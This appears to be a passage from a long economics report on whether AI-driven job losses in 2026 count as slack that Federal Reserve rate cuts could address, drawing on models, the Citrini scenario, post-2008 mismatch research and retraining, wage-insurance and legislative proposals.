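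By late 2026 the job cuts that companies blamed on AI had spread well beyond the technology industry, though some will take years. AI could still displace people faster than earlier technologies did. AT&T had to install machinery in every telephone exchange, and after twenty years it had converted only a little over half of its network. But an AI company can offer an improved model to every customer the same day. Barr pointed out that AI also learns from examples, so it can do work that nobody knows how to write rules for.

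The range of work that AI can do may matter even more than its speed. A young woman who could no longer become a telephone operator could become a typist, because dial switching did not automate typing. Software that can replace a claims clerk, however, may already be able to do much of a billing clerk's job. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone automation directly affected a much smaller share of jobs than AI might, but they also think few occupations today will disappear as abruptly as the operators' did.

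AI might also shorten the wait for new work. Barr thought it could help displaced workers learn new skills, and Cook expected it to let more people invent things and start companies. How much this would help depends on how quickly the old jobs disappear. Suppose AI eventually displaces 2 percent of the labor force, and each person needs two years to find other work. If the losses are spread evenly over eight years, about 0.5 percent of the labor force is waiting for new work at any time. If they all come within two years, that share peaks at 2 percent. Cutting the search to one year would lower the peak to 1 percent, still twice the share when losses are spread over eight years and the search takes two.

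## Whether AI unemployment would leave room for rate cuts

Before cutting rates to help people displaced by AI, the FOMC would need to judge whether more spending could put them back to work. Cook said a rise in unemployment during an AI boom "may not indicate increased slack". Economists have two main reasons to think it often would: spending can lag behind what companies can produce, and people who lose their jobs buy less.

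### When spending lags behind productivity

Suppose a company employs 100 people to make 100 desks a week, and AI raises output per worker by 4 percent. If the company passes the whole saving on to customers and they spend the same total amount, it sells 104 desks and still needs all 100 people. But many companies change their prices slowly. If this one lowers its price by only 1 percent, it sells 101 desks and needs about 97 people, leaving three as slack. A rate cut that raised spending by 3 percent would lift sales to 104 desks, and the company could rehire those three without raising its price.

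Galí (1996), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, found that employment fell persistently after technology improved, and showed that slow-moving prices could explain the fall. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, measured technology in a way that allowed for changes in how hard companies worked their staff and machines. They found that when technology improved, companies at first used much less labor and capital and cut their investment, while output hardly changed. In the version published in 2006, they reported that output rose strongly after several years, and that simple models with slow-moving prices fit the evidence.

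Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson disputed the finding in *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock*. They used an earlier version of the same technology measure and concluded that hours worked rise when technology improves. Fernald's *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements* showed that results from one common method depend heavily on how researchers treat long swings in productivity. Once he allowed for breaks in the productivity trend, hours fell sharply.

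Yi Wen, in a comment on Galí's article, argued that standard theory can explain the fall in employment without slow-moving prices. That supports Cook's argument a little, because if he is right, a fall in employment after a technology gain does not prove there is slack. But in standard theory people work less because they choose to, and Cook was worried about people who want jobs and can't find them.

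Cook could answer better by pointing to investment. Business investment fell sharply after the technology improvements that Basu and colleagues studied, which made the shortage of spending worse. In 2026, investment was rising rapidly well before AI had raised output much. Spending might still fall short of what the economy can produce once the construction boom ends, and Cook herself said in May 2025 that rapid productivity growth could leave slack.

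Her other answer is that the desk company might not want the same three people back. If AI now does the design work and the company is short of drivers, extra orders will push up drivers' pay and leave the designers unemployed.

### Rate cuts in a two-speed economy

Brault, Haghighi and Yang, economists at the Bank of Canada, model almost exactly this problem in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (2026). They divide the economy into a sector that adopts AI, which accounts for 30 percent of spending and workers, and a sector that does not. In the model, prices adjust slowly, employers can't cut wages, and workers can't change sectors.

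They compare two kinds of AI. With augmentation, workers keep their tasks and become 3 percent more productive. With automation, the share of tasks that machines do rises from 30 to 34 percent. Both would raise the AI sector's output by the same amount if everyone stayed employed. Both cause unemployment in that sector unless the central bank responds.

| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
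| Rate cut that restores full employment | 1.48 points | 3.34 points |
| The same, if workers can change sectors freely | 0.44 points | 1.05 points |
| Extra inflation for each point off unemployment | 1.98 points | 1.95 points |

A rate cut raises spending in both sectors. The AI sector has idle workers and can produce more, but the other sector is at full capacity and can only raise prices and pay. This supports the central step in Cook's argument even for augmentation, which people usually consider the harmless kind of AI.

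In this model, a rate cut reduces AI unemployment but adds about 2 percentage points to inflation for each point it takes off AI unemployment. That is roughly seven times as much inflation as Ball's estimate for the whole economy implies, because 70 percent of the extra spending goes to businesses that can't expand.

The exact numbers depend on assumptions that make the problem harder. In the automation case, companies compete for a fixed stock of machines, which drives up the cost of using them and raises prices. Brault and colleagues acknowledge that this effect would weaken if producers could supply more machines, as chipmakers eventually can. The numbers also depend on limits to workers' mobility, and the rate cut needed falls by more than two thirds if workers can move freely.

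How much a cut raises inflation also depends on the part of the economy that does not use AI. If businesses there are short of customers too, a cut lowers unemployment with almost no extra inflation. So to rule out a cut, Cook would need to show both that AI had displaced workers and that the employers who might hire them were already at capacity. The second point was doubtful in February 2026, when inflation was above target but hiring was weak across much of the economy.

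A tradeoff also doesn't mean that the FOMC should refuse to cut. Brault and colleagues based their model on a 2021 paper by Veronica Guerrieri, Guido Lorenzoni, Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning about demand moving from one sector to another. The four found that the best policy lets inflation run above target for a while, because prices and pay need to rise in the growing sector and employers in the shrinking one rarely cut wages.

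Brault and colleagues also warn that sustained low rates could delay workers' moves out of jobs that automation has made unnecessary. A weak economy can delay those moves too, as the Great Depression did for young women who would once have become telephone operators.

### When displaced workers stop spending

In a 2022 paper on the pandemic, Guerrieri and her co-authors also studied how a shock to one sector can spread. When restaurants closed, cooks lost their income and stopped buying other things, such as cars. If enough people in the closed businesses had little savings, and customers did not spend their restaurant money elsewhere, total demand could fall by more than total supply. Car workers could then lose their jobs even though no health rule had closed their factory.

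AI could have a similar effect. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims clerks with AI, and the clerks stop eating out. A waiter who loses his job as a result is cyclically unemployed, even though AI was the original cause. A rate cut could help him by bringing in other customers, whether or not it helped the clerks.

However, the insurer still processes claims without the clerks, whereas a closed restaurant produces nothing. The clerks' former pay goes to shareholders, to AI companies or to customers through lower premiums. Total spending falls only if these recipients spend less of the money than the clerks did.

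Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a case in which they do. Workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save much of any increase in their income. Automation raises capital's share of national income from 40 to 43 percent and could eventually make the economy 10 percent more productive. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate where it was, total capital income stays the same in their model, so:

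output after ÷ output before = 40 ÷ 43 = 0.93

Output falls by 7 percent, although the economy could produce more than before. Workers receive 57 percent of this smaller output, so their income drops by almost 12 percent. The unemployed in this slump count as economic slack.

Employers make the slump worse because each one ignores the sales that its layoffs cost other companies, a problem that *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) also describes. Suppose replacing a worker saves her employer $50,000, and her reduced spending costs ten similar companies, including her employer, $60,000 in total. Her employer bears only $6,000 of that loss, so it replaces her. If all ten companies do the same, each saves $50,000 but loses $60,000 in sales.

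In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a central bank can prevent the slump by keeping everyone employed, but inflation jumps at first. Employers need fewer people at existing wages, so full employment requires lower real wages. Because pay rarely falls in dollar terms, prices have to rise. This pressure on prices fades as companies add equipment and productivity grows. The model therefore supports both sides of the dispute, because AI creates slack but removing it adds to inflation for a time.

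It also concludes that the real interest rate that keeps everyone employed rises at first, because companies invest heavily to use the new technology. The rate later falls below its starting point as workers' lower share of income holds back consumer spending. Cook described the same sequence for the neutral rate in February. If this sequence is right, the case for cuts is weakest early in the investment boom and strongest after investment has slowed.

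Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump. The slump in their model happens only because the central bank fails to respond. They also leave out any lasting increase in the economy's growth rate, which could raise investment and spending.

### The Citrini scenario

Two days before Cook's speech, a small investment research firm published the most extreme version of this argument. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), based on an idea from the investor Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028. The authors call it "a scenario, not a prediction". It runs as follows:

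1. In 2026, companies find that they can use AI to build software they used to buy. Software firms lose revenue, lay people off and spend the savings on AI.
2. Other employers of office workers follow. A company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million.
3. Displaced professionals spend less and take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 drives for Uber and makes $45,000, and the extra competition pushes down other drivers' pay.
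4. Businesses that sell to consumers lose sales, so they replace more of their own staff with AI.
5. Software companies default on their loans in 2027. Borrowers with excellent credit begin to fall behind on their mortgages, and house prices drop in cities such as San Francisco.

In the memo, unemployment is 10.2 percent by June 2028, and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak. The memo calls the sequence a loop "with no natural brake".

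The next day, the Dow Jones index lost 821 points and IBM's shares dropped nearly 13 percent, according to Linas's newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that Shah then described a milder case on television, in which employers cut 5 percent of white-collar workers within 18 months. The memo assumes that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment lowers discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. At that ratio, Shah's case would lower that spending by 7.5 to 10 percent.

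Waller thought the report exaggerated the threat to jobs. "This is kind of an overstated thing," he said on the day of Cook's speech, as Curran reported. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes a longer reply published by the trading firm Citadel Securities and written by its strategist Frank Flight. Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent in a year. He also argued that replacing office workers on such a scale would take far more computing power than companies were using. The price of computing power would then rise until people were cheaper for some tasks, which he expected to slow the replacement.

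Flight's main objection was that AI profits do not disappear, because their owners spend them, invest them or pay them in tax. He said the scenario requires labor income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend nothing. That is too strong, since Fornaro and Wolf get a slump from a 3-point shift in income to owners who save more than workers do. But their slump also requires a passive central bank, and the Citrini scenario requires much larger job losses and a financial crisis. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky partly defended the memo by citing Engels' pause, though a long lag in wages would hurt workers without necessarily causing demand to collapse.

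Like Cook's warning, the memo casts doubt on rate cuts, which it says can ease the financial crisis but can't stop an AI agent from doing the product manager's work for $200 a month. Cook, however, was describing an economy with strong spending, where a cut would add to inflation. In the memo, consumers have stopped buying and the economy faces a "deflationary spiral". With so much slack, the FOMC could cut rates to zero with little fear of inflation, though that might not be enough. Continuum Economics' *AI, Fed and Inflation and Disinflation Risks* (2026) likewise said that rapid, large-scale job losses could cause a cyclical recession in which "the Fed slashes policy rates".

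The worst events in the memo take place in 2027 and 2028, so nobody can rule them out yet. But in its scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds starts to fall in late 2026 as investors prepare for weak consumer spending. In reality, the FOMC was raising rates by then because inflation was too high. Citrini had become more optimistic by June, when *Macro Memo* (Citrini, 2026) described the firm as "medium-term bullish on the US economy".

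### The mismatch dispute after 2008

The Fed had a similar argument after the financial crisis. In August 2010, with unemployment at about 9.5 percent, Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, noted that job vacancies had risen by about a fifth in a year while unemployment had not fallen. He calculated that unemployment would have been about 6.5 percent if it had kept its earlier relationship with vacancies. He blamed the difference on a mismatch between the available jobs and the people looking for work, and said the Fed could not turn construction workers into manufacturing workers. Cook's point about AI is essentially the same.

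Kocherlakota voted twice in 2011 against further efforts to stimulate the economy. A year later he changed his mind and proposed keeping the policy rate near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, as long as the inflation outlook stayed close to target.

Later research found much less mismatch than he had. Ayşegül Şahin, Joseph Song, Giorgio Topa and Giovanni Violante compared where the vacancies were with where the job seekers were, and estimated how many more people would have found work if they had been searching in the right fields. Mismatch across industries and occupations explained at most a third of the rise in unemployment, and mismatch across regions explained almost none. Mary Daly, Şahin and two other economists estimated in 2012 that the natural rate had risen from about 5 to 6 percent, and expected most of the increase to be temporary.

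Unemployment fell below 4 percent in 2018 and reached 3.5 percent in late 2019, while core PCE inflation stayed at or below about 2 percent. If most of the unemployment in 2010 had been permanent mismatch, inflation should have picked up long before then. FOMC members were slow to see this. In mid-2012 most of them put the long-run unemployment rate between 5.2 and 6 percent, and their median estimate did not fall to 4.1 percent until the end of 2019.

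Part of the mismatch probably disappeared because demand recovered. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers asked for less education and experience as unemployment fell. An employer who can insist on a degree when fifty people apply may decide to train someone when only three do. Workers who look structurally unemployed in a weak job market may therefore be employable in a strong one. This is the best historical evidence against Cook's claim about slack.

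Cook could reply that even a third of that roughly 5-point rise in unemployment is more than 1.5 percentage points. The housing crash had also clearly reduced spending, and inflation was low, so the FOMC could test with little risk how far unemployment would fall. In 2026, spending was strong and inflation was well above target. Builders also eventually needed carpenters again, but an employer whose software handles claims reliably may never need another claims clerk.

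The last difference may matter less than it seems, because most displaced workers need a new employer willing to train them rather than their old jobs back, and employers are more willing to train people when workers are scarce. But if AI can also do the jobs they would move to, as in Restrepo's model, the comparison with 2010 no longer holds.

### Telling the difference in time

Barr said policymakers would struggle to tell structural from cyclical unemployment in real time. The table shows how each should appear in five common measures.

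| Measure | Too little spending | AI mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Fall as unemployment rises | Stay high outside the exposed occupations |
| Wage growth | Slows in most jobs | Stays firm where employers are short of staff |
| Inflation | Slows | Slows little, and picks up after a rate cut |
| Spread across industries | Most industries cut jobs | Some cut jobs while others hire |
| Job-finding rates | Fall for almost everyone | Fall mainly for people from exposed occupations |

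Kocherlakota relied on the first of these. The Beveridge curve plots job vacancies against unemployment. In an ordinary downturn, the economy moves along the curve as vacancies fall and unemployment rises. If mismatch gets worse, the whole curve shifts outward, so unemployment is higher for any given number of vacancies.

The curve is often misleading. Peter Diamond and Şahin found that it had shifted outward in many recoveries since 1950, and that the shifts did not predict how low unemployment would eventually go. Employers can post a vacancy in a day but may take months to fill it. In 2022, Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers thought that vacancies could not fall far without a large rise in unemployment. Waller and the Fed economist Andrew Figura disagreed and were right. Vacancies fell from about 12 million to under 8 million by the second half of 2024, while unemployment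 rose only from 3.6 percent to a little over 4 percent. Vacancy figures are also published with a lag of more than a month.

AI could make vacancies still harder to interpret. If employers need fewer people overall, vacancies will fall as unemployment rises, just as they do in a recession. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which AI "applicants" compete with people for openings without spending time searching. In the simulation, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when customers buy little more at lower prices, and almost nothing when they buy much more. As the cost of AI approaches the cost of a worker, dismissals stop and AI displaces people only by filling openings. In that case, the FOMC would not see the displacement in layoff figures.

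Wages are a more direct test, because an employer who can't find staff usually has to pay more. But employers seldom cut pay, so wage growth slowed less after 2008 than high unemployment would suggest. Changes in who is working can also distort the average. Average hourly pay jumped almost 5 percent in April 2020 because so many low-paid people had lost their jobs. AI could lower the average by displacing well-paid programmers, and the FOMC might then mistake the drop for slack. The government's Employment Cost Index largely avoids this problem by holding the mix of jobs fixed, but it comes out only four times a year.

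Inflation responds slowly to slack and has many other causes. Core inflation slowed only to about 1 percent after the financial crisis, which led some economists to underestimate slack. Brault and colleagues found that, with augmentation, prices fall in the sector that uses AI and rise elsewhere after a rate cut. If the AI sector is large, the two changes can cancel out, so headline inflation looks fine even though the rest of the economy is overheating. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy*, adds that AI can change how companies set prices, and therefore how inflation behaves, even when slack has not changed.

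Comparing industries has misled economists before. In 1982 David Lilien argued that workers moving between industries had caused much of the unemployment of the 1970s. His evidence was that unemployment was high when job growth differed most between industries. Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz replied that recessions always hit some industries, such as construction, harder than others. Vacancies had also fallen when unemployment rose, which pointed to weak demand. Industry figures are also subject to large revisions. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted total jobs in March 2025 by 911,000.

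Job-finding rates may be the most useful measure of AI's effect on jobs, because so much of that effect seems to come through hiring. If former claims clerks take longer to find work while former cooks and electricians do not, weak spending is an unlikely cause. Kaymak found such a difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI. But monthly surveys include few unemployed people from any one occupation, so the estimates are imprecise. Continuum Economics noted that in early 2026, Americans' estimate of their chance of finding a new job within three months was as low as in the pandemic recession. That points to a wider problem than AI exposure, although it measures expectations rather than actual job-finding.

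By late 2026 these measures conflicted. Weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI looked structural, while hourly pay growth of 3 percent suggested some slack. Inflation was almost useless as a test because tariffs, energy and data centers were also affecting prices.

Economists can combine such evidence into an estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, but the margin of error is wide. In the 1990s, Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson estimated that the 1990 rate was probably between 5.1 and 7.7 percent. Under the balanced-approach rule, the suggested policy rate at the top of that range is 5.2 percentage points higher than at the bottom.

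### Which mistake would cost more

Since the FOMC could easily be wrong, it has to consider the consequences of each mistake. The table shows the first year of a hypothetical rise in unemployment from 4.3 to 5.3 percent, or about 1.7 million people, using the Phillips curve with Ball's estimate of 0.28.

| | The increase is all slack | None of it is slack |
|---|---|---|
| The FOMC cuts until unemployment is 4.3% | Inflation matches expectations | Inflation is 0.3 points above expectations |
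| The FOMC holds and unemployment stays at 5.3% | 1.7 million people are needlessly out of work, and inflation is 0.3 points below expectations | Inflation matches expectations |

On these numbers, wrongly holding rates looks much worse than wrongly cutting them. Most people would accept an extra 0.3 points of inflation so that 1.7 million more people could have work. If the increase in inflation is nearer the 2 points in Brault and colleagues' model, the choice is much harder.

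Inflation also does more harm if the Fed keeps rates too low for long and people come to expect rising prices. Musalem pointed out that interest rates stayed high long after the Great Inflation had begun to ease, because the public no longer trusted the Fed. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982. A long period of wrongly low rates could therefore hurt employment too.

Keeping rates too high also does lasting damage to the earnings of laid-off workers and new graduates. The FOMC might also run out of room to cut. It cut the policy rate by about 5 percentage points in 2007 and 2008, to zero, and unemployment still reached 10 percent. After the September 2026 increase, the rate was about 3.9 percent. If AI eventually lowers the neutral rate, as Fornaro and Wolf expect, the policy rate would be more likely to reach zero again if the FOMC responded late.

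How much the FOMC can justify cutting depends heavily on where inflation starts. If inflation is at 2 percent and the public is confident that it will stay there, the committee can risk a cut and see what happens. By the autumn of 2026 inflation had been above target for years, so the same rise in unemployment would justify a smaller cut. Even then, holding rates steady would make sense only if the committee was fairly sure that almost none of the new unemployment was slack, and the evidence from after 2008 gives little reason to be that sure.

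The committee would also notice a mistaken cut more easily than a mistaken hold, because pay and prices would start to rise faster within a year or two. After a mistaken hold, inflation would slow, and officials might credit AI's productivity gains when the real cause was weak spending. After 2008, officials took most of a decade to lower their estimates of the natural rate.

That is an argument for cutting in small steps and watching pay in occupations less exposed to AI. If wages for nurses and electricians rose quickly while displaced office workers stayed unemployed, the FOMC would have good evidence that Cook was right. But a rate cut takes many months to affect hiring, so the committee would have to make several more decisions before it could see the effects of the first cut.

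## What policies other than interest rates could do

Cook said that "education, workforce, and other policy that is nonmonetary" might address AI unemployment better than interest rates, but she did not propose a program. Congress, not the Fed, would have to pay for most of these policies, and the states run unemployment insurance, public colleges and most occupational licensing.

Training and hiring subsidies aim to move people into jobs that employers want to fill. If they moved enough people, the natural rate of unemployment would fall and the FOMC would have more room to cut rates. Insurance payments mainly replace lost income, although some designs also encourage people to return to work sooner.

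Barr said in February that the historical record of helping workers through this kind of transition was "not encouraging", citing *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025). That paper, which the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz wrote for the 2025 Jackson Hole conference, is mainly about wage inequality. Katz argued that the pay gap between more and less educated Americans narrowed from 1910 to 1950 because schools turned out educated workers faster than new technology raised the demand for them. The gap widened after 1980, and he attributed about three quarters of that reversal to slower growth in the supply of graduates.

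This is good evidence that education can help a country adapt to technology, but education works over decades and mostly through people who are still in school, so it offers little to a 45-year-old claims clerk. Some of the best evidence on adults comes from Katz's other work, and it is more encouraging than Barr's remark.

### Training for one industry

A sectoral program trains people for jobs in a particular local industry and works closely with its employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four evaluations that randomly assigned places among qualified applicants. One evaluated WorkAdvance, which enrolled 2,564 people at four organizations between 2011 and 2013, according to MDRC, the research group that ran the trial. Staff screened applicants, taught them a trade, found them jobs and stayed in touch with them and their employers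 afterward.

Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supports people through one to three years of community college, mostly for health care jobs such as nursing. Year Up gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship, often at a large company. The table shows how much more people earned if a program offered them a place, whether or not they finished it.

| Program | Earlier gain | Latest measured gain | Cost per person |
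|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | 14% in year 2 | 12% in year 6–7 | about $4,500 to $7,500 |
| Project QUEST | 21% in year 6 | 15% in year 11 | about $10,500, plus college costs |
| Year Up | 39% in year 2 | 34% in year 5 | about $23,100 |

These are some of the largest and most lasting gains from any American training program. Katz and colleagues think one reason is that employers provide too little training of this kind. A hospital that pays to train a technician may lose her to another hospital, so it prefers to hire someone another employer has trained.

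The programs did much less for employment than for pay. WorkAdvance raised the share of people with jobs by about 5 percentage points in the second year, but that effect had disappeared by the fifth or sixth. Project QUEST had little lasting effect on employment. People who did not get a place usually found work too, but in worse jobs. This limits how far such programs can address the problem Cook described, because helping a cashier become a medical technician is worthwhile but barely changes the unemployment rate.

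The results also may not carry over to workers displaced by AI. The programs mostly served low-income people without college degrees, and the screening picked unusually motivated applicants. Even within WorkAdvance, where all four providers used the same basic model, St. Nick's Alliance in New York raised earnings very little.

Training can also help one person at another's expense. In a French experiment that Katz and colleagues describe, young people who got help with their job search took some jobs that others would have found, mainly where unemployment was high. Sectoral programs try to avoid this by choosing industries short of workers, but there would be fewer such industries if AI weakened hiring almost everywhere.

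### General retraining and trade assistance

Most government training is less selective and less closely tied to employers, and has a much weaker record. Roodman and Massenkoff examined the research in *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, written for Anthropic, where Massenkoff works. According to Work Shift's *Reforms Worth Making*, which summarizes their findings from 56 randomized studies, the average program lasted six months and cost about $13,000 per person. It raised employment by about 2 percentage points and earnings by $800 a year.

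At that rate, retraining a million people would cost $13 billion and put about 20,000 more of them in work, which would lower the national unemployment rate by roughly a hundredth of a percentage point. The extra earnings would take 16 years to match the cost. Roodman and Massenkoff concluded that such effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate". Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* reviews American public retraining since 1933 and also finds little evidence that it has worked.

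Roodman and Massenkoff found that attempts to copy the sectoral programs have often failed. It can take years to win employers' trust and learn which skills a region needs. The successful programs cost $10,000 to $45,000 per learner, according to Work Shift. None was designed for laid-off lawyers or programmers, who might need years of study to earn as much as they did before.

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest American precedent for helping people who lose jobs to a specific economic change. Congress created it in 1962 for workers displaced by imports. It offered training, income support, help with job searches and money for moving. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes it as falling short, partly because it failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. Congress let the program's authority to accept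 new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

TAA may have done more for the people it did reach. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman compared similar workers who were approved or denied largely by chance, because some government investigators approved applications more readily than others. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years. The yearly gain lasted through the worst years after the layoff but had faded to nothing by the end of the decade.

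Roodman and Massenkoff think a similar program is worth considering for people who can show that they lost their jobs because of AI, but few could. When a factory closes because of imports, its lost orders are evidence of the cause. An insurer may adopt AI, lose a client and reorganize its claims office in the same year, which makes it hard to tell why a worker there was laid off. Many of the jobs AI has affected so far are also ones that companies never filled. It would be simpler and fairer to help displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs.

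### When AI can do the new job too

Per Scholas and Year Up, which produced some of the best results, train people largely for jobs in information technology, and Year Up also trains them for jobs in business and finance. Much of that work is now heavily exposed to AI, and the trials took place before ChatGPT. Someone who spent 2024 learning entry-level programming may have graduated into one of the weakest parts of the job market.

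Good training programs can change what they teach. Per Scholas trained people to repair and refurbish computers in the early 2000s, and a decade later it trained them for a wider range of technology jobs. Participants' earnings rose by a similar proportion both times, though the program had years to make the change.

Shorter courses are less risky when nobody knows how long an occupation will last. Per Scholas raised earnings by about $28,700 per person over five years, at a net cost of about $4,500. A graduate whose new job lasted only two or three years would probably still gain overall. Project QUEST probably needs about nine years to recover its costs, so it depends on nursing and similar work surviving AI for longer than that. That seems a reasonable assumption, since much of a nurse's work is physical.

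The New York Fed's *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) compared people who received federal job training from 2012 to 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations, but by about a quarter less than for other workers. Those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training, which casts some doubt on the popular advice to move toward AI.

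The gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Training therefore seems to depend on strong demand for workers. Similarly, employers became less choosy about education and experience when unemployment fell after 2008. Cook presented education and workforce programs as better targeted than interest rates. But if the FOMC kept rates high enough to weaken hiring, those programs would probably help fewer people.

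### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance pays people part of their former wage while they look for work, usually for up to 26 weeks. This gives displaced workers time to find a suitable job or finish a short course, and it lets them keep buying things, which limits the damage to other businesses. In *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to show that people cut their spending by more than 10 percent when their benefits ran out.

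Unemployment benefits reach the people who need them without raising spending across the whole economy the way a rate cut does. Suppose AI adds 1 percentage point to unemployment, or about 1.7 million people. Paying each of them $500 a week for a year would cost about $44 billion, less than 0.2 percent of national output, so the effect on inflation should be small. But the payments don't create jobs, and longer benefits lead some people to take longer to find work.

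Benefits also normally depend on past earnings, so a new graduate who can't find a first job usually gets nothing. Yet the clearest signs of an AI effect are among young people whom companies did not hire.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at a lower wage. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers aged 50 or older could receive half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 for most of the 2010s. An eligible clerk who went from earning $48,000 to $40,000 could receive $4,000 a year.

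She gets the money only if she works, so she has a reason to accept a job sooner. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Those who qualified were more likely to be working in the first years after losing their jobs. They also earned more in total over the longer run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The researchers calculated that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits.

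This makes wage insurance unusually relevant to Cook's problem. It compensates displaced workers for part of their losses, and it can also reduce unemployment without a rate cut by shortening their job search. But the evidence comes from older workers with modest pay. People who earned more than $50,000 in their new job were ineligible, a limit that would exclude many of the professionals whose work AI can do. Covering them would cost more, and the insurance would still help only those who found new jobs.

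### Subsidies for entry-level jobs

A hiring subsidy pays an employer to take on someone it might otherwise not hire, such as a recent graduate. Rachel Lipson, a former adviser in the Biden administration, recommends first identifying why young people can't find work. According to Work Shift's summary of her paper, they may lack skills, fail to find employers who want them, face a shortage of jobs, or cost more than they initially produce. Training addresses only a lack of skills. A subsidy makes the most sense when a beginner would become valuable after a year or two but AI is cheaper in the meantime.

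The number of apprentices in France more than doubled, to about 1 million, in the five years after the government began paying employers a large subsidy for each one. The increase shows that companies respond to money, but not how many apprentices would have found similar jobs without the subsidy. Lipson acknowledges that governments may pay for training that companies would have provided anyway. If a government pays $5,000 per hire and four out of five hires would have happened regardless, each additional job costs $25,000.

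An apprenticeship also offers more than a temporary subsidy, because the apprentice learns a trade and often earns a credential. The risk is again that she learns a narrow set of tasks that AI soon takes over.

### Bills and proposals by December 2026

Members of Congress had introduced a series of bills on AI and jobs by late 2026, many of them built around training, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports. The most ambitious came from Democrats:

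- Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced a House bill on August 7, according to Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). It would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).
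- Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, to which the companies that benefit most from AI would contribute. Supporters quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say it would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential and a stronger safety net.
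- Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23. It would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers and allow up to 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

None of the three bills had become law by early December. Republicans controlled the Senate. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one.

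Wyden's 8.5 percent unemployment threshold suits a severe recession better than the AI transition Cook warned about. If AI raised unemployment from 4.3 to 5.3 percent, displaced workers might need a year to retrain but could not get the full 52 weeks of benefits. A trigger based on how long people stay unemployed would work better in that case.

Data collection had more bipartisan support. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that a Republican and a Democratic senator were pressing for better figures on AI and work. Such figures would help Congress decide whom to help and help the FOMC judge how much unemployment was structural, though they would not help anyone find a job. New York already asks employers that report mass layoffs whether automation was a reason.

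The Trump administration concentrated on training for skilled trades. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, then labor secretary, said in October 2025 that she did not expect "a hollowing out of anything", according to Tech Brew's *We will adapt to AI in the workforce, US labor secretary says* (2025). In March 2026 her deputy, Keith Sonderling, told an OpenAI forum that the Labor Department was focusing on the electricians and heating and cooling technicians who build data centers, and on the technical staff who will run them.

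More electricians would ease one of the shortages that Cook blamed for inflation, so this policy could help with both of the Fed's goals. But most of the construction jobs are temporary. Work Shift reports that OpenAI expects a planned site in Ohio to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 long-term ones. The policy also does little for office workers who can't or don't want to become electricians.

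AI companies have also made proposals. According to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, Google endorsed eight bipartisan measures, including tax credits for teaching AI skills. For a milder rise in unemployment, Anthropic proposed training grants, wage insurance and easier occupational licensing, which would let displaced workers enter some trades sooner. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Brookings, 2026) includes cost estimates. In June, Brookings described all these ideas as a mixture rather than a single plan, and saw states taking the lead.

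### How much should government do?

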